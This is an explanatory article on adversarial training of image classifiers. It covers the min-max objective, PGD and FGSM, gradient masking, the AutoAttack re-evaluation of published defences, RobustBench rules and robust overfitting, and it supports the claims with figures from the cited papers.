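# Sources of robustness gains in adversarial training of neural network classifiers

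## What does adversarial training optimise, and where can a method change it?

Adversarial training aims to stop small, deliberately chosen changes to an input from altering a classifier's answer. During training, an algorithm perturbs each image to raise the network's loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Researchers have published many variants since the method appeared in 2013 and 2014, often claiming higher accuracy under attack. Judging those claims requires knowing what the basic method optimises.

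In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the difference. An input deliberately altered to cause a wrong prediction is called an adversarial example. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled several slightly altered photographs of other things "ostrich". Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

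*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples using a dot product. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average absolute value $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With $\epsilon$ = 0.03 and $m$ = 0.01, the sum grows by about 0.92, although each value changes by only 0.03. Random noise changes the sum much less because its contributions mostly cancel.

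### The threat model and the scores

A claim of robustness means little without a statement of what the attacker may do. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) uses "threat model" for all the adversarial conditions under which a defence is designed and tested. In work on adversarial training, the term mostly has a narrower sense, the set of perturbations the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10, the usual set allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8 in either direction. This is an $\ell_\infty$ bound, which limits the largest single change but not the number of pixels changed. It is a rough proxy for whether the image still looks the same to a person. The attacker normally also has full access to the network, including its gradients, which makes the attack white-box. A black-box attacker can at most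 query the network and see its outputs.

The network's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. If the first class is the true one, the loss is 0.41. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others, which here is 1. If a perturbation moves the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the true class's probability falls to 0.37, the loss rises to 0.99 and the margin falls to −0.3, where a negative margin means the network's answer is wrong.

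Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation, because another allowed perturbation might succeed on an image where the attack failed.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the average:

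$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its label, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed perturbations and $L$ the loss. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the perturbed images that the attack produces.

This objective is attractive because a low value would guarantee robustness. If the cross-entropy stays below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every allowed perturbation of an image, the true class always keeps more than half the probability, so no allowed attack can change the answer. However, computing the objective requires finding the maximum cross-entropy over all allowed perturbations.

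Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a quick way to look for the perturbation that maximises the loss, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. This gives the exact maximum for logistic regression but not for a deep network, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was meant for speed.

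Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed set back to its edge. The table shows how a single update changes three colour values of one image, with a bound of 8 and a step size of 2. The gradients are invented for the example.

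| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 100 | 150 | 252 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 142 to 158 | 244 to 255 |
| Random starting point | 103 | 143 | 253 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.02 | −0.40 | 0.001 |
| After a step of 2 along the sign | 105 | 141 | 255 |
| After projection | 105 | 142 | 255 |

Value B overshoots its allowed range, so the attack clips it to 142. Value C can't exceed 255, the maximum pixel value. The gradient for B is 400 times the gradient for C, but the step is 2 for both because the update uses only the sign. The attack then computes a new gradient at (105, 142, 255) and repeats.

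The baseline method, PGD-AT, trains with cross-entropy on PGD examples. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. They saw no benefit in using several starting points per image, because each image gets a new one each time it comes up in training. Each update takes eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while ordinary training takes one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), who used a ten-step attack in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown from adversarial training at more than tenfold.

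### Why training only approximates the inner maximum

The loss of a deep network, viewed as a function of the input, has many local peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the peaks lay far apart, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. This is decent evidence, but, as they partly concede, isolated higher peaks could exist where gradient steps don't lead. The test also used only PGD on cross-entropy, so it could not show what an attack with a different loss would find.

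Seven-step PGD can also miss wrong answers that a longer run finds, even on a network trained against it. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in its training and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The label "PGD-20" doesn't fully specify an attack either, because it leaves out the step size. Zhang and colleagues report 47.04% under 20 smaller steps for what looks like the same network (the clean accuracy matches).

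Using a weak inner attack such as FGSM can badly hurt adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation sizes, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and have no robustness to PGD.

Another gap would remain even with unlimited steps, because the attack maximises cross-entropy, which is only a surrogate for misclassification. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, shown here with illustrative numbers. A classifier has ten classes, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. Perturbation A gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so the classifier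 is still right, with a loss of 2.21. Perturbation B gives the true class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the adversarial example, B.

Replacing the classification error with a surrogate such as cross-entropy is sound for the defender, because lowering a (suitably scaled) upper bound on the error also limits the error. The attacker has no such guarantee, since raising an upper bound need not raise the error. Robey and colleagues therefore let the attack maximise the largest rival logit minus the true one, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed, and keep cross-entropy for training the weights. They report robustness comparable to that of standard adversarial training. Although the flaw is real, this result suggests caution about its importance, since correcting it did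 not by itself produce a large gain in accuracy.

The weight update also relies on an approximation. PGD-AT finds a perturbed image, holds it fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the perturbation is an exact maximum, because the gradient there is the gradient of the inner maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, because nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues add that the theorem requires smoothness, but common network components have kinks. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the perturbation falls well short of the maximum. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a related objection from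 Latorre and colleagues, that a step which lowers the loss at one adversarial example can raise it at another near the same image. In practice, the adversarial training loss falls steadily, which is the main reason people accept the approximation.

### One formula for the variants

Most variants fit a single template:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),\,t_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,R\big(h_\theta(x_i),\,h_\theta(x'_i)\big)\Big]$$

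The sum runs over the $n$ training examples, $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is the training loss. A method can change any of the other parts.

| Part | What it is | Its setting in PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|
| $x'_i$ | The perturbed image, and the attack that finds it | PGD on cross-entropy |
| $\tilde{x}_i$ | The input that goes into the loss | $x'_i$ |
| $t_i$ | The target | The true label, with probability 1 |
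| $w_i$ | The weight of the example | 1 for every example |
| $\lambda R$ | A penalty and its strength | None |
| $h_\theta$ | The layer whose values the penalty compares | None |

The attack alone offers many choices. PGD-AT looks for the perturbed image with the highest loss, while friendly adversarial training looks for the one with the lowest loss among those the network gets wrong by a set margin. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general algorithm that separates the attack's loss and label from those used for the weight update. Anyone who changes the target must therefore also decide whether the attack uses the new target or the old one.

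A method can train on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised half the loss on the clean image plus half the loss on its FGSM version. In the template, each image enters the sum twice, once clean and once perturbed, with a weight of 0.5 each time.

The main families of methods each change some part of this objective. Output-consistency penalties, the best known being TRADES, put the clean image into the loss and use $R$ to penalise divergence between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Mixup replaces $\tilde{x}_i$ with a pixel-by-pixel blend of two images and $t_i$ with the same blend of their labels. Feature-level methods take $h_\theta$ from a hidden layer, so that the penalty compares internal activations, or have the attack maximise a distance between features. Reweighting changes $w_i$ so that some examples count more than others.

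Methods rarely change only one slot in the formula, though. For example, a new penalty often comes with a new attack to match. Changing one slot can also have the same effect as changing something outside the formula. Under plain gradient descent with no other terms, doubling every $w_i$ is equivalent to doubling the learning rate. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), a reweighting method, avoids this particular effect by scaling its weights to average 1.

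### Three explanations of a gain

Suppose a variant scores three points higher than PGD-AT. Its inventors will usually attribute the gain to the new objective. If they are right, the gain should remain when both methods use the same settings for everything else in training and are tested against strong attacks.

A robustness gain may instead come from the rest of the training recipe, which includes whatever the template leaves out or holds fixed: the optimiser and learning rate, the number of epochs, the rule for choosing when to stop, the data, and the network. Network size alone can make training fail. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image. Zhao and colleagues compiled a comparison of ImageNet models in which robust accuracy ranges from 35.5% for a network with 25 million parameters to 71.0% for one with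 about a billion. The two networks also differ in architecture, number of epochs, attack steps and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to size or any other single difference.

Even the earliest results on adversarial training combined the effects of separate changes. Goodfellow and colleagues first reported that adversarial training cut a digit classifier's clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then reduced the average error to 0.78% by using a much larger network and stopping training when error on adversarial validation images stopped improving. The larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training, so size alone does not explain the improvement. But the drop from 0.84% to 0.78% could still come from the larger network, the new stopping rule, or both.

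A reported gain may also come from the evaluation. A training change can leave the network about as easy to fool as before while making the usual attack worse at fooling it. This happens under gradient masking, where the gradients mislead the attack, and it's one reason researchers now often test with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. GAIRAT shows how large the effect can be. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under PGD-20, against 46.73% for PGD-AT. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the method and changed the attack only by multiplying the logits by 10 before the softmax, which doesn't affect which class the network predicts. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.89%, while PGD-AT did better under the modified attack than under the ordinary one. When each method is scored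 by its lowest accuracy across the attacks they list, GAIRAT trails PGD-AT by nearly three points instead of leading by seven.

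## When does a higher score reflect a weaker attack instead of a stronger model?

Robust accuracy rises when a network becomes harder to fool, but also when the attack works less well on that network. GAIRAT's lead over PGD-AT, for example, reflected a failing attack and vanished under a slightly modified one.

### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this share is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, and exact methods don't scale to large networks. An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the allowed perturbations, so its score can be too high but never too low.

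Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for some images, that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. Occasionally this bound is close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a digit classifier proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is between 93.32% and 93.96%.

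Croce and Hein judged provable methods uncompetitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and certified lower bounds on robust accuracy are usually far too low to be useful for networks not trained for certification. Comparisons between training methods therefore rest on the upper bounds that attacks provide, and these comparisons are fair only if both bounds are about equally loose. If an attack overestimates the old method's robust accuracy by one point and the new method's by five, a measured gain of three points is actually a loss of one.

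### How a training change can break an attack

Under gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't help an attacker find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 with claims of robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences whose claims held up.

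Masking does not require any intent to hide gradients. It can come from a saturated softmax, meaning one that gives the true class a probability of almost exactly 1. Let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $t_k$ its target, which is 1 for the true class $y$ and 0 for the others. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{k} (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

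Following this gradient lowers the true logit, whose factor is $-(1-p_y)$, and raises the others. If three classes have logits (30, 0, 0) and the first is the true class, $1-p_y$ is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The largest number below 1 that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away from 1, so the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. The computed loss and the term that should lower the true logit are then both zero. The other two terms are around 10⁻¹³, so they stay nonzero in 32 bits but round to zero in 16 bits. At a logit gap above roughly 104, they round to zero in 32 bits too.

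PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient is normally enough. But if the gradient is exactly zero, it has no sign and the attack doesn't move the input. Dividing the logits (30, 0, 0) by ten gives (3, 0, 0). This keeps the predicted class the same but raises $1-p_y$ to about 0.09, so the attack has a usable gradient again.

Croce and Hein showed that large logits can weaken PGD, using a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon and colleagues, 2019). They ran 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits alone made the same attack far more effective. A training method that happens to produce large logits can therefore raise measured robust accuracy without changing the decision boundaries.

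Attacks can also fail because the loss surface is rugged. A gradient gives the slope at one point, which helps an attack only if the slope is similar a short distance away. The k-Winners-Take-All defence (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2020) keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which activations survive, which makes the network's output jump. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a deliberate design for masking gradients. Ordinary training can also produce a rugged surface by accident.

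Randomness at test time makes each gradient a noisy sample. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, drops activations at random whenever the network runs, so the gradient from one run may differ substantially from the next. Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients of ten runs at each attack step, a technique called expectation over transformation, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a perturbation bound of 0.031 (about 8/255). Adversarially trained networks are mostly deterministic at test time, so saturation and ruggedness are more likely problems for them.

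### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and the habit of testing with only one type of attack. They built AutoAttack to fix these problems without requiring the user to tune anything.

Its basic component is Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation bound. In a 100-step run, it first checks its progress after step 22, then checks more often. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best point found. It does the same if the best loss has stalled while the step size stayed constant.

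APGD can maximise cross-entropy, but it can also maximise the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k\neq y} z_k \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the negative of the logit margin, so the loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $c$ scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (30, 15, 0) therefore both give a loss of −1/2, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.41 for the first set to about 0.0000003 for the second.

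Changing the loss lowered measured robust accuracy more than automating the step size did. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD, which sets its step size automatically, left 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%. A plain margin loss, which is the DLR loss without its denominator, averaged 49.46%, but on individual networks it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did.

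AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss to push the score of one chosen wrong class above that of the true class. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. The targeted loss changes the denominator to $z_{(1)}-(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})/2$, because with the original denominator the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class. Targeting can make the attack much stronger. On a network from MMA training, a method that enlarges the distance from images to the decision boundary, accuracy was 50.26% under the untargeted DLR attack and 41.74% under the targeted one.

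| Attack | How it searches | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Raises the usual loss, with automatic step sizes | Robustness that depended on a badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | Pushes towards each of nine wrong classes in turn | Saturated softmax, and weaknesses towards a class that an untargeted attack ignores |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, using gradients of the logits | Some masked gradients, including those lost in the softmax |
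| Square | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Discontinuous networks and other cases where gradients mislead |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combined score can be lower than the score under any single attack, since the attacks may succeed on different images.

### What happened to published scores

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and by more than 30 points in eight. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original paper had used an attack that needed much more computation. The table gives six of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, at a perturbation bound of 8/255 or 0.031. Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang, 2019) perturbs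 labels as well as images. Pang and colleagues (2020) trained the network in the last row with a replacement for softmax cross-entropy and without adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
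| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Cross-entropy replacement | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks agreed to within half a point on PGD-AT, but cross-entropy APGD and targeted DLR differed by 40 points on bilateral adversarial training. FAB failed completely on k-Winners-Take-All, where Square did best. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while cross-entropy APGD was 89 points behind on one network.

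These results changed the ranking of methods as well as the scores. Among the other 24 CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison at 8/255, seven had a higher reported robust accuracy than PGD-AT but scored below it under AutoAttack. Even sound methods such as PGD-AT and TRADES each fell by about three points, as much as many of the gains claimed for later variants. A variant's AutoAttack score should therefore never be compared with a baseline's PGD-20 score, or vice versa.

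The re-test dates from 2020, and many papers since then have reported AutoAttack results from the start. The re-test is still the best evidence of how wrong a published score could be when researchers chose their own attack.

### How much of the error is rounding?

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that floating-point error is a root cause of these failures. They keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale the logits before every step, dividing them by the gap between the two largest logits and multiplying them by a factor $t^*$, which is recomputed each time to minimise the bound on the relative error. While the network still classifies the input correctly, this amounts to choosing the scale $c$ that maximises $c(1-p_y)$. The probability saturates if the scale is too large, and the gradient shrinks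 along with the logits if it is too small.

The neural-level-sets network kept 79.12% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with ordinary cross-entropy, but only 40.12% with the rescaled loss, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%. Rounding explains most of the difference between the two losses. It also explains why the plain margin loss, which involves no exponentials, was about as effective as the rescaled loss, reducing accuracy to 40.07%.

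On most other CIFAR-10 networks, the rescaled loss lowered accuracy about two or three points more than cross-entropy did. Rounding is a less convincing explanation here, because Croce and colleagues found the robust networks in their collection to be markedly underconfident, the opposite of saturated. Rescaling the logits also changes how strongly the gradient favours the closest rival class over the rest, which may account for much of the improvement. On one MMA-trained network, the rescaled loss reduced accuracy to 47.05% while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%, so some overestimates have little to do with numerical error.

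Rounding can mask gradients even in networks trained without a defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots. APGD and PGD failed against three convolutional networks with standard training because backpropagation returned gradients of zero. Switching to a modified DLR loss fixed the problem. The original DLR loss uses the third-largest logit in its denominator, and a two-class problem has only two logits.

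### Warning signs

A query-based attack should not beat a white-box attack, which has access to the same information and more. If it does, that is a sign that the white-box attack is too weak. In the table, Square is eight points weaker than cross-entropy APGD on PGD-AT, as expected, but 32 points stronger on the neural-level-sets network. The gap can be easy to miss, though. On bilateral adversarial training, Square beats cross-entropy APGD by only three points, although both overestimate the robustness by about 40 points.

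If accuracy keeps falling when an attack is given more steps or restarts, the original attack had not finished. On k-Winners-Take-All, Croce and Hein doubled Square's query limit to 10,000 and added restarts, and accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0% (measured on 500 images). If accuracy stops falling as the same attack runs longer, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because the attack itself may be poor. Croce and Hein found that the loss under fixed-step PGD levels off after a few steps, often well below what APGD reaches.

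With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could turn any image into a picture of something else, so accuracy should drop to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. The ballot classifiers failed this test because they kept some accuracy however much Mahmood and colleagues let the attack change the image. Athalye and colleagues add that something is wrong if a larger bound does not help the attacker, if one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

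These checks take little effort and are worth running, but passing them does not rule out gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test anyway. They studied defences that inject noise into the network, and argue that masking can be present without the listed signs.

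### A training run that defeats its own attack

Single-step adversarial training can produce masking unintentionally. It replaces the many PGD steps with one FGSM step, usually from a random starting point, which takes far less compute. This can work well enough that a network Wong and colleagues (2020) trained this way kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests, close to PGD-AT despite being a smaller network. But a run can also collapse within a few epochs, a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes very accurate on FGSM examples and loses all resistance to PGD.

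Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a typical case on CIFAR-10 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. The table compares the checkpoint that had the best PGD-10 accuracy with the final network from the same run. These scores should not be compared with results at 8/255, because they analyze such runs with a bound of 16/255.

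| Accuracy (%) | Best checkpoint | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.69 | 80.80 |
| FGSM | 34.31 | 76.62 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 26.01 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 17.85 | 0.00 |
| AutoAttack | 12.63 | 0.00 |

Clean and FGSM accuracy both improved greatly, so anyone who monitored only those two would have kept the worthless network. Even the best checkpoint shows a warning sign, because its accuracy falls when PGD goes from 10 steps to 50 and falls again under AutoAttack.

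The cause of the collapse is less settled. FGSM computes its perturbations from the network's own gradient, so the weights can change in ways that make the perturbations harmless or even helpful, and these changes lower the training loss. The 2026 paper compares the perturbations to the triggers in a backdoor attack, where a hidden pattern in the input determines the answer. It proposes that the perturbations come to carry a pattern for each class, and that the network learns to classify by that pattern instead of the image. When the researchers added a training term that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class, the collapse did not occur, and the final network kept 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 and 14.76% under AutoAttack. This result fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the added term could also prevent the collapse simply by making the perturbations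 more varied.

Multi-step training is much less prone to this failure, though the training loss still rewards it. Any variant that changes the training attack gives the network a new attack to adapt to, so the evaluation must include attacks not used in training.

### What AutoAttack can miss

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks, with the same budget, on every network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using complete knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model.

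Thermometer encoding, a defence that Athalye and colleagues attacked, replaces each pixel value with a string of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Gradients can't pass through this step function, so the defence's inventors wrote a special attack for it, used that attack for adversarial training and claimed 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own results contained a warning sign, since adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than under their white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as usual but replaced the step function with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of ordinary adversarial training without the encoding, because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

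Tramèr and colleagues later found the same pattern in other defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training. Several were less robust than adversarial training alone. They studied thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them without needing new techniques, although nearly all came with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors. For most of the defences, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model. Typically, the inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had chosen a loss whose maximum need not be an adversarial example, as in Robey and colleagues' example with cross-entropy.

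Most variants of adversarial training are easier to test than these defences because they produce an ordinary differentiable network. AutoAttack suits such networks well. For the top three entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking that Croce and colleagues published, stronger evaluations lowered the AutoAttack score by at most 0.06 points. The risk of an inflated score is greater for variants that reshape the logits or the loss surface. *AUTO-ART*, a survey and testing framework by Talluri (2026), cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences by handling cases where one part of the loss dominates the gradient. It also cites a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES masks gradients under some settings.

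Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but later work partly challenges this. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to choose the combination of attacks, which AutoAttack's designers had chosen by hand. Talluri's framework screens networks for masking before running attacks that need more compute, and he reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged really had the problem. That figure, from a single-author preprint, doesn't measure how many masked networks the screening missed. Talluri also cites more informative results from Carlini and colleagues (2025), who set language-model agents to break defences. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified, puzzle-like tasks but on only 13% of real defence code. A stronger language model reached 54% and 21%. On this evidence, automation can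 do part of the work, but a careful person is still needed to attack an unfamiliar defence.

Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks better than most other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the defences that do so, but notes that it lowers clean accuracy and does not transfer to other threat models.

### The rules of RobustBench

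RobustBench is a public ranking that uses a standard test and allows adaptive ones. The rules that Croce and colleagues had set out by 2021 exclude three kinds of classifier because standard attacks are unreliable on them: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with any randomness at test time, and those that run an optimisation loop to classify an image. The $\ell_\infty$ bound is fixed at the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet.

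The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted figures. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found, and outsiders can submit adaptive attacks to lower it. AutoAttack flags its own result when it looks unreliable, and the organisers then run further tests. The lowest known accuracy is the better number for comparing published networks, though a popular network may have a lower one partly because more people have attacked it.

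The ranking also marks entries that used extra training data, since this gives a clear advantage, but it compares whole networks, not training objectives. The top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 were all very large. Two of them used extra data, and the third used synthetic images that did not count as extra data under the rules. A high rank is good evidence that a network is robust, but it doesn't show which part of the training recipe made it robust.

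## How much of a reported gain comes from training settings?

Papers on new objectives often treat training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, as minor details. Two studies from 2020 found that changing some of these settings affects robust accuracy more than switching from PGD-AT to TRADES.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy peaks and then falls as adversarial training continues, whereas an ordinary image classifier's test accuracy usually keeps rising slowly or levels off. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network. They trained it for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy under the PGD-10 attack peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by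 the end, although the loss on adversarial training images kept falling.

They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried. The table lists accuracy under PGD, in percent, converted from their error rates.

| Dataset | Bound | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
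| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain, because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of training one from scratch, and its accuracy varied widely between epochs. The size of the drop from overfitting also depends on the threat model. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares perturbation bounds from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and reports milder overfitting at 2/255.

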